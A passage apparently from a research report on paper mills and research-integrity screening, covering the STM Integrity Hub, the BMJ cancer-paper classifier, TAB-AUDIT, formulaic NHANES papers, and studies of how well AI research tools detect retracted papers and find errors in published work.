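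Mills also cite their own papers, possibly as a service for clients who pay for citations. This can produce a group of papers that cite each other heavily while the rest of the field ignores them. Small specialities show much the same pattern, so citation patterns are more useful alongside other signs, such as missing or unusual statements about funding and ethics.

### Simultaneous submission and the STM Integrity Hub

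Mills may send one manuscript to several journals at once and wait for any of them to accept it. An individual editor sees only their own journal's submissions, and readers and research agents see none, so publishers have to pool their records to detect the duplicates.

STM, an international association of academic publishers, launched the Integrity Hub for this purpose in 2022. The Hub looks for duplicate submissions across journals, publishers and submission systems, and was screening more than 20,000 manuscripts a month by May 2024, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *The Research Integrity Hub* (2024). It also runs tools from outside companies, including Adam Day's Clear Skies. Some screening is automatic, and integrity staff can request further checks on particular manuscripts. The fact sheets from STM (2025) and STM (2026) give these figures:

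| | September 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Papers screened each month | 125,000 | 200,000 |
| Publishers using the Hub | more than 35 | more than 50 |
| Screening tools | 15 | 20 |
| Suspected mill submissions intercepted each month | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |

Screening grew by 60%, but the number of interceptions stayed at 1,000, so the intercepted share fell from 0.8% to 0.5%. Mills may be avoiding the publishers that use the Hub, or the new members may receive fewer mill papers. A simpler explanation is that nobody updated the number of interceptions, since the 2026 sheet still dates its data to September 2025. AIP Publishing, a member of the Hub, says the figure is based on the participating publishers' own estimates.

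Both shares are well below the 2% to 46% of submissions that journals have reported as coming from mills, a range quoted by Scancar and colleagues. Either the Hub's members receive unusually few mill papers or a lot of them get through. The published figures aren't enough to tell which, because they don't include how many mill papers the Hub missed or how many of its interceptions were mistakes.

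### The BMJ classifier for cancer research

Baptiste Scancar, Jennifer Byrne, David Causeur and Adrian Barnett published the most thoroughly documented screening tool in the *BMJ* in January 2026. The tool uses only a paper's title and abstract, which are usually free even when the full text isn't.

The starting data came from the Retraction Watch database, where 5,657 retracted papers in PubMed had the tag "Paper Mill". Of these, 2,270 were original cancer studies, and 2,202 of those still had their original text instead of a retraction notice. The database's staff assigned the tag based on their interpretation of each publisher's notice, so the strength of the evidence behind it varies.

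Finding 2,202 genuine papers for comparison was harder, because a random sample of cancer papers would include undetected mill products. The researchers instead chose controls that they thought mills were unlikely to have written:

- About a third came from Sweden, Finland and Norway, which had no recorded paper-mill retractions.
- Another third came from four leading journals (*Cell*, *Cancer Cell*, *Molecular Cell* and *The EMBO Journal*), by authors outside China, Taiwan and the Nordic countries.
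- A further 600 were among the most cited cancer papers from Taiwan, where most scientists speak Mandarin but only one paper in the cancer data had a mill-related retraction.
- The remaining 101 were by researchers at Chinese institutions and had appeared in the same four journals.

The researchers removed any control that had drawn a complaint on PubPeer. They then trained BERT, a fairly small language model that is suited to sorting text rather than writing it. The classifier works as follows:

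1. Split the title and abstract into sentences.
2. Estimate for each sentence the probability that it comes from a mill paper.
3. Average these probabilities over the whole text.
4. Flag the paper if the average exceeds a threshold, which the researchers chose to keep false alarms rare.

If an abstract had six sentences with probabilities of .90, .80, .95, .40, .70 and .85, its average would be .77. One formulaic sentence in an otherwise unusual abstract has little effect on this average.

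The researchers tested the classifier on 551 papers held back from training. It flagged 239 of 276 mill papers (a sensitivity of 87%) and left 263 of 275 controls unflagged (a specificity of 96%). They also tested it on 3,094 suspected mill papers listed by image-integrity experts and 3,100 new controls. Sensitivity was again 87%, and specificity was 99%. The second sensitivity result is more impressive because the experts had identified those papers from their images, while the classifier used only text.

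In a further check, the classifier flagged 72% of 873 cancer papers in which earlier studies had found wrong nucleotide sequences or problematic cell lines, compared with about 10% of cancer papers in general. This is good evidence that different signals identify many of the same papers. But some of the gap could be due to subject matter, since papers about particular genes are common both in this group and among the paper-mill articles used to train the classifier.

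Scancar and colleagues then screened 2,647,471 cancer papers from 1999 to 2024 and flagged 261,245, or 9.87%. The flagged share rose from around 1% in the early 2000s to over 15% in the early 2020s. In the top tenth of journals by impact factor, it passed 10% in 2022, so an agent can't avoid these papers by reading only prestigious journals. Rates were highest for gastric cancer (22%), bone cancer (21%) and liver cancer (20%), and were under 2% for epidemiology.

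### How many of the flags are right?

The positive predictive value, the share of flags that are correct, depends on what share of papers really come from mills. This table uses the classifier's sensitivity of 87% and both specificities. The flag counts are for 1,000 papers at 96% specificity.

| True share from mills | Correct flags | False flags | Predictive value at 96% specificity | Predictive value at 99% specificity |
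|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 87 | 36 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| 3% | 26 | 39 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| 1% | 9 | 40 | 0.18 | 0.47 |

A small difference in specificity can determine whether most flags are right. If 3% of biomedical papers come from mills, as Day estimates, most flags would be wrong at 96% specificity and most would be right at 99%. In fields such as epidemiology, where mill papers seem to be rare, at least half of flags may be wrong even at 99% specificity.

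The overall flag rate can also be turned into an estimate of prevalence. If a share *p* of papers comes from mills, the expected flag rate is

*Se* × *p* + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *p*)

Setting this equal to the flag rate of 9.87% gives a prevalence *p* of about 7% if specificity is 96%, and about 10% if it is 99%. But if specificity on ordinary cancer papers were 92.5%, the same flag rate would fit a prevalence of only 3%.

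A shortfall of that size is quite possible, because the controls were not ordinary papers. An abstract in *Cell* probably looks less like a mill product than the abstract of an honest but routine study of one gene in one tumour type, and the validation sets contained few such studies. However, the classifier flagged only about 1% of papers from the early 2000s, so its false-alarm rate on those papers can't have been much above 1%. This is somewhat reassuring, but the low rate may not hold for recent papers, because they cover different topics and the mill papers used for training came mostly from 2013 to 2023.

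Scancar and colleagues estimate the classifier's predictive value at about 0.7, assuming a prevalence of 10%. Three journals were already using it on cancer manuscripts, with people making every final decision. The journals don't tell authors about a flag, and the researchers have not released the model or its code, because paper mills could use either to adjust their templates. A research agent therefore can't download the classifier and run it.

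### Is the classifier biased against Chinese authors?

The classifier flagged 36% of cancer papers from Chinese institutions and 2% of those from the United States. Mills may really sell more papers in China, where other investigations have also found many mill papers. But most of the mill papers used in training had Chinese authors, while only 5% of the controls came from Chinese institutions. A model trained on such data could learn to treat the way Chinese scientists write English, or the topics they study, as a sign of fraud.

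Scancar and colleagues reply by analysing the classifier's mistakes. It wrongly flagged only 39 of 3,375 controls. It missed 433 mill papers, and 90% of these had a first author in China, compared with 47% of all papers in the validation sets. They argue that a classifier that simply flagged writing by Chinese authors would not miss so many Chinese mill papers.

Chinese papers made up 90% of the mill papers the classifier missed, which is about what one would expect if nationality made no difference to its sensitivity. Comparing that figure with their 47% share of the validation sets is misleading, because half of the papers in those sets were controls and only mill papers can be missed. The controls came mainly from Nordic institutions and four leading journals, so few of them can have been Chinese. For Chinese papers to make up 47% of the total, they must have been roughly 90% of the mill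 papers.

The low number of false alarms doesn't settle the question either, because there were so few Chinese controls that the classifier had little opportunity to flag an honest Chinese paper by mistake. The Chinese controls in the training set also came from some of the world's most selective journals. Including Taiwanese papers was a sensible attempt to separate language from fraud, but they too were an elite sample, chosen for their citations.

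This evidence doesn't show that the classifier is biased, but it can't rule bias out. A better test, which Scancar and colleagues suggest for future work, would be to verify a larger and more varied set of Chinese papers by hand. Until somebody does this, an agent that excluded flagged papers might discard much sound research from Chinese hospitals, with no way to measure how much.

### What generative AI does to these signals

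Tortured phrases come from software that replaces words one at a time. A modern language model can reword a whole paragraph while keeping terms such as "breast cancer" intact. It can also write a hundred differently worded abstracts from one template, which weakens any classifier that depends on repeated sentences. The phrase lists are still worth running because old tortured papers will remain in the literature, but the absence of such phrases in a recent paper is only weak evidence that it is genuine.

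The number of papers flagged by the BMJ classifier stopped growing after 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. Scancar and colleagues suggest that countermeasures may have been working, that mills may have used AI to move to new templates, or that PubMed may not yet have listed all the recent papers. If mills did change their templates, the classifier would be missing a growing share of their output.

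AI leaves some new traces. The Screener now looks for text that ChatGPT users forgot to delete, but this catches only careless users. References to papers that don't exist are a more widespread sign. 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机*, interviewed Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, whose team screened about 2.5 million biomedical papers and found about 4 made-up references per 10,000 papers in 2023 and 56.9 per 10,000 in early 2026.

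A made-up reference shows that nobody checked the reference list properly, but it does not show that the study is fake. Topaz began the project after an AI tool inserted a false reference into his commentary and he missed it despite checking. The main technical problem was separating invented references from typing errors and shortened titles, because his team had more than 97 million references to verify and their system was, by his account, 91% accurate. Made-up references are also still rare. Even if each one were in a different paper, only about 0.6% of papers would have one.

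### TAB-AUDIT: checking the tables instead

The numbers in a fake paper might still reveal it even if the prose no longer does. Huang and colleagues tested a detector called TAB-AUDIT on fake papers about language technology. It is based on the idea that a language model can easily copy the layout of a results table but has more trouble inventing natural-looking results.

To make convincing fakes, Huang and colleagues grouped recent papers by topic and gave GPT-4o the abstracts of related ones. The model then proposed a study and wrote it up in full, including tables of results from experiments that never took place. The genuine papers covered similar topics and had appeared online within the month before the team collected them, so the language models were unlikely to have seen them in training.

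The detector separates each table into its words (titles, headings and row labels) and its digits. A small language model then measures the perplexity of each part, which is how surprising it finds the text on average. For a sequence of *n* tokens, or pieces of text, it is

PPL = exp(−(1/*n*) × Σ log *p*ᵢ)

where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the *i*th token after reading those before it. If the model gives every digit a probability of 1/10, the perplexity of the digits is 10. If it gives every word a probability of 1/4, the perplexity of the words is 4. The gap of 6 is the table's mismatch, which the detector puts on a logarithmic scale.

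Fabricated tables tended to have a larger mismatch between headings and numbers, with ordinary headings above unusual digits. They were also tidier than real tables, with more repeated values, more columns that rose or fell steadily, and fewer decimal places. TAB-AUDIT takes the median of each feature across a paper's tables and passes these medians to a standard classifier.

Huang and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector would wrongly flag about 5% of genuine papers; the actual rate was 5.4% in both tests. At this setting, it caught 93.3% of the papers by GPT-4o but only 21.8% of those by the newer GPT-5.2. The overall scores reported earlier, 0.987 and 0.883, make this decline look much smaller. If 3% of papers were fabricated, about 35% of flagged papers would actually be fake if GPT-4o had written the fakes, and about 11% if GPT-5.2 had.

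Even GPT-5.2 is no longer a recent model, so the current version of TAB-AUDIT probably catches few of the fakes that could be made today. Retraining it on newer fakes would help for a while. Checking tables still seems better than checking prose, since Binoculars, a general detector of AI-written text, caught only 38.5% of the GPT-4o papers by their tables and wrongly flagged 10.8% of the genuine ones.

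The test also left out AI-written papers that report real experiments, which are increasingly common. All the genuine papers had human authors and all the AI-written ones had invented results, so nobody knows how the detector would treat a paper that is both AI-written and genuine. The detector may also miss a single invented table among several real ones, because one table has little effect on the median.

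### Formulaic papers from open health data

A mill can avoid inventing data by using real data that anyone can download, often from the US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES). NHANES records many characteristics and health conditions of its participants, so an author can pick one characteristic and one disease, test whether they are associated, and fill in a standard manuscript. AI tools make each of these steps faster.

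Spick (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, searched for NHANES papers of this kind and found 341 over a decade. There were about four a year from 2014 to 2021, and 190 in 2024 by 9 October.

GRIM, baseline tests and searches for copied rows are useless against such a paper, because its participants are real and its statistics can be perfectly consistent. The weakness is in the design, which looks at one factor at a time although most diseases have many interacting causes. Testing many pairs of factors and diseases also produces false findings by chance. If 100 authors each test a factor that has no connection with a disease, about five will get a p-value below .05, and those five results will be the easiest to publish. The papers in Spick's search did not allow for this risk.

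Some of the papers also used only certain survey years or groups of participants without a clear reason. This allows authors to try different subsets until one gives a significant result, though it can be innocent, such as when the survey measured something only in some years. A reader can look for the combination of a single factor, no correction for multiple tests and an unexplained choice of data. A paper with all three is weak evidence whether a mill, a hurried student or an AI system produced it. Spick's count doesn't show how many of the papers came from mills.

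Lumbard and Routledge (2025), in *Open science and transparency are our strongest tools*, argue that data transparency should now count as a frontline defence against misconduct. The NHANES papers are an awkward case for that view because open data made them easy to produce. However, anyone who suspects that the authors chose convenient years can easily check by using the same data to rerun the analysis on all of them.

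## Do AI research tools notice that a paper has been retracted?

A retracted paper should be the easiest kind of bad paper to avoid, because somebody has already investigated it and published the result. An AI tool can learn of the retraction from its model's training data or by looking the paper up when a user asks a question. Models that could not search recognised fewer than one in five prominent retractions. Tools that could search varied from giving clear warnings to giving none. Nearly all of this evidence dates from 2024 and 2025 and concerns models that their developers have since replaced.

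### What models retain from training

The clearest evidence on whether models recall retractions from their training is Thelwall's April 2026 study of three offline models. He chose 161 retracted papers that the training data was likely to cover. All had drawn heavy attention in the news, on Wikipedia or on social media, and journals had retracted them at least nine months before the models' training data ended. He asked each model directly whether each paper had been retracted. GPT OSS 120B recognised 29 of the retractions (18%), Gemma 3 27B recognised 25 (16%) and DeepSeek R1 recognised 19 (12%).

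The models tended to recognise the same papers. All three were right about 14 of them, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their answers were independent. Some retractions are probably so widely discussed that most models pick them up. All three missed 125 of the papers, or 78%.

Even when a model correctly identified a retraction, its explanation was often wrong. Gemma 3 attributed the retraction of a well-known superconductivity paper partly to "data fabrication". The journal's notice said the paper misdescribed the origin of the materials, the measurements and the data processing. An agent that copied Gemma's explanation into a report would be accusing the researchers of fabricating data, which the notice did not allege.

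False alarms were rare. Thelwall put the same question to the models about 34,070 articles from eight journals, and from titles and abstracts they wrongly reported a retraction in 28 of about 48,800 usable answers (0.06%). But retractions are rare too. If journals retract 2 papers in 1,000 and a model recognises 15% of them, the average for these three, the positive predictive value is

(0.15 × 0.002) / (0.15 × 0.002 + 0.0006 × 0.998) ≈ 0.33

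Only about a third of the model's retraction claims would then be correct. The true figure is probably lower, because most retractions get far less publicity than the ones in the test. Some of the false claims looked convincing. One included a full retraction notice, with a list of supposedly plagiarised papers, attributed to a journal that had never published the article.

Users don't usually ask whether a paper has been retracted. *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues, 2025) describes a September 2024 test in which ChatGPT 4o-mini assessed the quality of 217 prominent papers from their titles and abstracts. Journals had retracted most of these papers and had issued corrections or expressions of concern for others. ChatGPT assessed each paper 30 times, using the four-level scale by which the UK grades university research.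 None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 73% of the papers received an average grade between "internationally excellent" and "world leading". The model's training cutoff explains very little of this, since only eight of the papers first attracted serious concerns after it.

The researchers did not ask ChatGPT about retraction "because that's not what a user would do", Thelwall told Khedkar in *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles*. The study therefore can't show whether the model lacked the information or had it and didn't use it. For two other papers, the researchers accidentally submitted a retraction notice instead of the abstract, and ChatGPT gave them average grades of 1.01 and 1.13, close to the bottom of the scale. The low grades may partly reflect how little research a notice contains, but the model evidently did respond to a warning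 when it was in the text it was given.

The same team took 61 claims from retracted papers and asked ChatGPT ten times whether each was true. About two thirds of the answers supported the claim at least partly, and 1.1% called it false. Retracted papers can make true claims, so these figures aren't error rates. But some of the endorsements were plainly wrong. For example, ChatGPT supported the claim that *Acinonyx kurteni* is the earliest known cheetah, a claim that rests on a single forged fossil described in a paper retracted in 2012. Its answers were more cautious about Covid-19, the subject of three of the five claims for which every answer expressed doubt.

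### Asking a chatbot to check a reference list

Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a 2025 test in which Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 references and asked which papers had been retracted. Fifty were retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, the researcher with the most retractions on Retraction Watch's leaderboard. Another 50 were papers of his that are still valid, and 32 were by other people named J. Boldt.

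On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's valid papers, compared with about 4.5% of those by his namesakes, which suggests that they relied partly on the author's reputation. A user who trusted an average chatbot would have deleted about ten sound references and kept more than 25 retracted ones.

Three months later, the researchers repeated the test with seven of the chatbots and got different answers, some of which put papers in a new category, "worth double-checking". Metze considers such hedging useless in practice. That is a little harsh, since a suggestion to check a paper can be valuable, but with error rates this high a careful author would have to look up every reference anyway.

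### Nine free tools and 15 retracted papers

The broadest comparison of tools appeared in May 2026. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free services between June and September 2025. They used the ten most cited retracted papers and the five that journals had retracted most recently as of 23 May 2025. For each paper, they asked a tool to do five things:

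1. Give an overview of publications on the paper's keywords.
2. List relevant articles on the topic.
3. Summarise the paper, given its title and authors.
4. Say whether the paper had been retracted.
5. Explain why it had been retracted.

The researchers asked every question twice. The table shows how many papers each tool handled correctly on all five questions, how many it included in its topic overviews without a warning, and how often its score changed when they repeated a question.

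| Tool | All five correct (of 15) | Included without warning (of 15) | Changed scores (of 75) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 | 7 | 6 | 12 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 | 17 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 | 19 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 | 7 |

With only 15 papers, most of this ranking could be luck. The 95% confidence interval for ChatGPT 5's success rate runs from about 30% to 75%, which includes the results for every other general-purpose tool except Copilot, whose 27% falls just below it. Luck is a less likely explanation for the three research tools that scored zero, because each of their intervals reaches only about 20%.

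An answer that called a paper "controversial" or "heavily criticized" without saying that the journal had retracted it counted as wrong. This is sensible, because a reader could easily take "controversial" to mean that the finding might still be valid. But requiring five correct answers out of five makes the tools look worse than they were on any single question. If the answers were independent, a tool that got each one right 88% of the time would have a perfect score on only 53% of the papers, which is ChatGPT 5's result.

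Other features of the design made the test easier. In the fifth question, Labenbacher and colleagues told the tool that the paper had been retracted. They didn't in the fourth, but the correct answer was "yes" for all 15 papers, so a tool that called every paper retracted would have scored full marks on that question. They later added a control group of sound papers but asked the tools only the first two questions about them, so the study can't detect false alarms of the kind Metze found.

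On the first two questions, a tool got credit for leaving out the retracted paper, whether it had detected the retraction, chosen a better study or lacked the paper in its database. In the control test, tools found the sound paper in up to 90% of cases, which suggests that gaps in coverage were not the main reason for the omissions. However, the researchers ran that test later, on newer versions of the tools. One of the retracted papers was the original report of the PREDIMED diet trial. A good answer would direct the reader to the journal's revised version, but a yes-or-no score can't show whether a tool did this.

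For a research agent, the overview results matter more than the perfect scores, because users normally give an agent a topic rather than the title of a suspect paper. In their overviews, the tools included between 2 and 8 of the 15 papers without a warning.

### When the retracted paper is the answer

In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek-v3 and Grok 3 the conclusions of 93 retracted stem-cell papers and asked which study had reached each one.

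| Model | Used a retracted paper | Mentioned the retraction | Invented a reference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ChatGPT-4o | 74 | 46 | 5 |
| Grok 3 | 69 | 32 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 1 | 0 | 82 |

(The paper's text gives slightly different counts in places; these are from its summary table.)

A tool harms readers when it uses a retracted paper without warning them. How often this happens depends on how often the model finds the paper and how often it then mentions the retraction. ChatGPT-4o used a retracted paper without a warning in 28 of its 93 answers (30%), and Grok 3 did so in 37 (40%). DeepSeek-v3 did so only once, but it invented references in 82 answers, and a low rate of citing retracted work is reassuring only if the tool can find real papers. None of the models wrongly called any of 20 sound papers retracted, though DeepSeek-v3 invented references for all 20.

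Dedicated research tools did worse in a test by journalists. *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (MIT Technology Review, 2025) reports that in June 2025 the magazine's staff asked four tools questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. Consensus cited 18 of the papers, Ai2 ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit 5, and none noted any of the retractions. An earlier study used the same papers to test ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, which referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in three.

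The companies' replies were informative:

- Consensus's co-founder, Christian Salem, said that until recently the company "didn't have great retraction data". It had since combined data from publishers, aggregators, its own web crawling and Retraction Watch.
- Elicit said that it removes papers flagged by OpenAlex and was still gathering other sources of retraction data.
- Ai2 said that its tool did not automatically detect or remove retracted papers.
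- Perplexity said that it does not claim to be completely accurate.

OpenAI did not comment to the magazine. Its help pages did not mention retractions in June 2025, when Thelwall and colleagues checked them. The company's support chatbot told them that ChatGPT would not automatically alert users to retracted research or filter it out, but a chatbot's reply is not an official statement of company policy.

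When the magazine repeated its test in August 2025, Consensus cited 5 retracted papers, down from 18. Other changes to the product may have contributed, but the drop suggests that better retraction data can quickly remove much of the problem without a more capable language model. Consensus had no fully correct results in Labenbacher and colleagues' study, but that study ran from June to September, so the score may partly reflect the tool before its retraction data improved.

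### Famous and obscure retractions

AI research tools may warn about a retraction that was widely publicized but miss one that was not. In June 2025 the Singapore librarian Tay, in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, compared how such tools handled two retracted papers from 2020. (Retrieval-augmented generation is writing based on retrieved documents.) One was a *Nature Communications* article on mentorship in science, whose retraction had set off wide discussion. The other was a paper that its authors and journal retracted quietly in June 2021, after a reader spotted errors in the analysis. It had drawn one Retraction Watch post and one short PubPeer comment.

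Elicit, Ai2 Scholar QA and the deep-research modes of OpenAI, Gemini and Perplexity mentioned that the famous paper had been retracted. Scite Assistant, SciSpace, Undermind and Primo Research Assistant summarised the paper without mentioning the retraction. Scopus AI left the paper out of its results.

Ai2 Scholar QA missed the obscure paper's retraction, probably because it had found the first retraction through later articles that discussed it. Such articles are an unreliable source of warnings, since only about one in twenty later citations mentions a retraction. OpenAI's and Gemini's deep-research modes still succeeded because they searched the open web and found the Retraction Watch post. A general search engine may therefore be better than a specialised index of papers for finding retractions, at least when somebody has written about them.

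Elicit, SciSpace and Scite Assistant did not return the obscure paper at first. Tay got SciSpace to show it by filtering by year and journal, and got Scite Assistant to use it by building a custom collection, but he never found it in Elicit. He guesses that some tools rank retracted papers much lower, and that the famous paper's many citations outweighed this penalty. If so, the protection is weakest for the retracted papers that researchers cite most. Tay tested only one paper of each kind, so his results are more useful for finding ways the tools can fail than for ranking them.

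### Where the warning drops out

The simplest reason a tool misses a retraction is that its index is out of date. Academic search tools usually work from a stored copy of publication records, and if the company last updated that copy before a paper was retracted, the copy won't show the retraction. Tay told MIT Technology Review that most academic search engines don't check retraction data in real time. Labenbacher and colleagues suspect this explains the poor results of the specialised research tools, several of which rely on their own databases and don't regularly synchronise them with outside records.

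Even an up-to-date index can lack the field that records a retraction, because publishers and databases often fail to pass it on. Undermind missed the famous retraction but caught the obscure one. When Tay compared the two reference lists, he found that Undermind's record of the obscure paper had "RETRACTED" in the title and its record of the famous one did not, so the model had a warning to use only for the obscure paper.

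A third failure comes from cached copies. MSK Library's *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation* describes a search for a breast cancer paper that its journal retracted on 12 May 2025. The publisher's website and PubMed both showed prominent warnings, but SciSpace offered what appeared to be the original PDF, without a watermark. When the librarians asked SciSpace's chat function about a retraction, it replied that the paper did not discuss one. This was true but unhelpful, because a paper's original text can't mention its later retraction. Consensus also gave no warning, but it linked to the publisher's page, which had one.

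AI tools can also miss a retraction when a user uploads the paper. Tay gave several tools a PDF of a retracted paper that was not marked as retracted and asked for a summary. Google's NotebookLM gave no warning, which was expected because it works only from the files a user supplies. OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no warning either, even though o3 could search the web.

Sometimes a tool receives the warning but leaves it out of its answer because the model hasn't been told to look for it or report it. Tay also uploaded a PDF with "RETRACTED" stamped across the page, and NotebookLM, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Scite Assistant, Elicit and SciSpace all summarised it without mentioning the retraction. He reports that the stamp often has no effect unless the user asks about retraction. The text-extraction software may have dropped some stamps, but that can't be the whole explanation if the tools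 mention the retraction when asked directly.

Search tools can lose a warning in the same way. Scite and Primo correctly marked the famous paper as retracted in their search results, but their assistants summarised it without mentioning the retraction. In MSK Library's test, the word "RETRACTED" appeared throughout Elicit's plain-text view of the breast cancer paper but not in its summary. A label on the results page therefore doesn't protect people who read only the generated answer, as users of research agents often do.

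Chauhan (2026) argues in *Dead Science Walking* that AI systems that generate and select hypotheses may lose their awareness of retractions if an automated evaluator rewards fluent, novel claims without scoring that awareness. The argument is theoretical, and Chauhan has not measured the effect in a deployed system.

These causes need different fixes. Better models could make more use of a warning that is already in the text, but they can't read a retraction field that is missing from the record or a notice that the tool hasn't fetched.

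### What is known about models from 2026

Every systematic test described here, including the study Thelwall published in April 2026, used models or services from 2025 or earlier. Newer models have since replaced ChatGPT 4o-mini, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-v3, Grok 3, Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.5 and ChatGPT 5, the best performer in Labenbacher and colleagues' comparison. The free services they tested may also have been weaker than the paid versions of the time. These scores therefore don't establish the error rate of a current research agent.

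The newest evidence is anecdotal and comes from a handful of questions, too few to show how often AI tools miss retractions. For *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, McIntosh and Agrawal (2026) asked ChatGPT in October 2026 whether there was any trustworthy research on how soy labels affect taste. It recommended a study by Brian Wansink as "the most directly relevant" and described it as peer-reviewed, without mentioning that the journal had retracted it in April 2017. They report the same pattern when they asked for a trustworthy article on TIGIT, a protein that helps regulate immune cells. The soy study had been retracted more than nine years earlier and Wansink's case is famous, so a training cutoff or a slow index update is unlikely to explain that omission.

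## Can AI agents carry out the integrity checks themselves?

Many bad papers have no retraction notice, so an agent would have to examine the papers themselves. AI models became far better at finding errors between early 2025 and mid-2026, and they can rerun a study's analysis if the data are available. But they can raise many false alarms, and finding errors is a different task from recognising a careful fabrication.

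### What an agent has to do

To run one of the forensic tests, an agent has to:

1. extract the numbers from the text, tables and footnotes;
2. decide whether the test applies to them;
3. run the test as code;
4. decide what the result means.

Running the GRIM test takes only a few lines of code, which give the same answer every time, so there is no reason to have a language model do the arithmetic without running code.

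A mistake in extracting a paper's numbers can look like a mistake in the paper itself. Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, while preparing papers for a benchmark called SPOT. The software that converted the PDFs to text garbled some equations, and the models then reported the garbled equations as errors in the papers. The researchers had GPT-4.1 correct each page against screenshots, then checked every page by hand. An agent that reads 30 papers to answer a user's question won't have its text corrected and checked this way.

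The other two steps need judgement. For example, a correct mean can fail GRIM if one patient skipped the question, and the paper may mention this only in a footnote. An agent that overlooked the footnote would wrongly report the mean as impossible.

| Check | What code or a lookup can do | What the agent has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| GRIM | Test whether any whole-number total fits the mean | Whether the data are whole numbers, and how many people answered |
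| Statcheck | Recalculate the p-value | Whether the authors used a one-sided test or an adjustment |
| Carlisle's baseline test | Combine the p-values | Whether correlation or a mislabelled standard deviation explains the result |
| INSPECT-SR | Find retractions and registration dates | How serious each concern is, and the overall verdict |

A language model's one real advantage over older programs such as statcheck is that it can use information from anywhere in the paper, including tables, footnotes and supplementary files.

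The main benchmarks test whether models can find many kinds of errors, which is not quite the same as running checks like GRIM or INSPECT-SR correctly. For example, only 4 of the 91 errors in SPOT concern statistical reporting. A high score makes it plausible that an agent could run these checks well, but doesn't establish it.

### From one error in five to nearly all of them

SPOT consists of 83 papers in ten fields, all from 2024 or later. The papers' authors had acknowledged every error, and each error was serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. Son and colleagues gave ten models the text and images of each paper and asked them to list every error and its location.

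All ten models did poorly. The best, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of the errors it reported matched a known one. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 10.1%, and none of the others found more than about 6%. The models were also inconsistent, seldom finding the same errors again over eight runs. When o3 had four attempts at each paper, its success rate rose to 37.8%.

The models found different kinds of errors. Given four attempts, o3 found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated figures. GPT-4.1 found 44.4% of the duplicated figures and almost none of the errors in equations. An agent built on a single model could therefore have missed a whole category of problems.

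The 6.1% figure probably understates the models' precision. Son and colleagues counted a report as false if it didn't match a known error, and thought it very unlikely that the models had found real errors nobody had recorded. Later work makes that assumption doubtful, at least for some fields.

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker from GPT-5 and ran it on 2,500 papers from three leading machine learning venues. The model first lists objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas or numbers that differ between the text and a table. A second pass removes false positives and marks any mistake that could change how a reader understands the results. The checker found at least one mistake in 99.2% of the papers, and an average of 4.7 per paper.

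Most of these mistakes seem to be real. The researchers reviewed 316 of them, from 60 papers, and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. To measure recall, they planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60%. It also caught a published paper that described a data set of about 0.3 million pairs as having 30 million. The checker had no search tool, so it must have learned the correct size in training.

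These figures look much better than SPOT's, but the two tests are hard to compare because most of the mistakes the GPT-5 checker finds are minor. The reviewers considered 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes substantive. The checker marked 62 of those 86 as substantive, along with 14 that the reviewers considered minor.

A research agent needs to know how severe a mistake is. If nearly every paper contains a mistake, flagging a paper for having one provides almost no information. At the checker's average rate, an agent that read 30 such papers would collect about 140 flags. Around 24 of them would be false, and most of the rest would not affect the answer.

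### The CRED benchmark

The best evidence of progress comes from CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects), because it gives older and newer models the same kind of test. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, needed a way to check 1,000 economics papers that AI had written for their policy evaluation project. They wrote a codebook of errors that such papers can contain and measured how many planted errors each model could find.

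The first reasoning models, from early 2025, found around 30% of the errors. By February 2026 the best models found five in six, and in July 2026 OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. The lowest price at which a model could find half of the errors fell about 90-fold in a year. Cost used to be a good reason not to check every paper an agent reads, but it is ceasing to be one.

There are reasons not to expect 99% on real papers, though. The figure comes from papers with one planted error each, and recall fell when a paper contained more than one. The score also covers only the kinds of error defined in the codebook. And an error inserted into a finished AI-written paper may be easier to spot than one that the authors, two reviewers and an editor all missed.

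Users also need to know a model's precision, because a program that reported every possible error in every paper would have perfect recall. The model that achieved 99% recall has no matching precision figure, because Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott had an expert judge the precision of an earlier model, Codex 5.5, which was the leader when they chose it.

This gap matters because when few papers have a serious error, even a modest rate of false alarms can make most of an agent's warnings wrong. The agent's confidence wouldn't help much in telling the false alarms from the real errors, since Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found the models' confidence scores too unreliable to decide which papers a person can skip.

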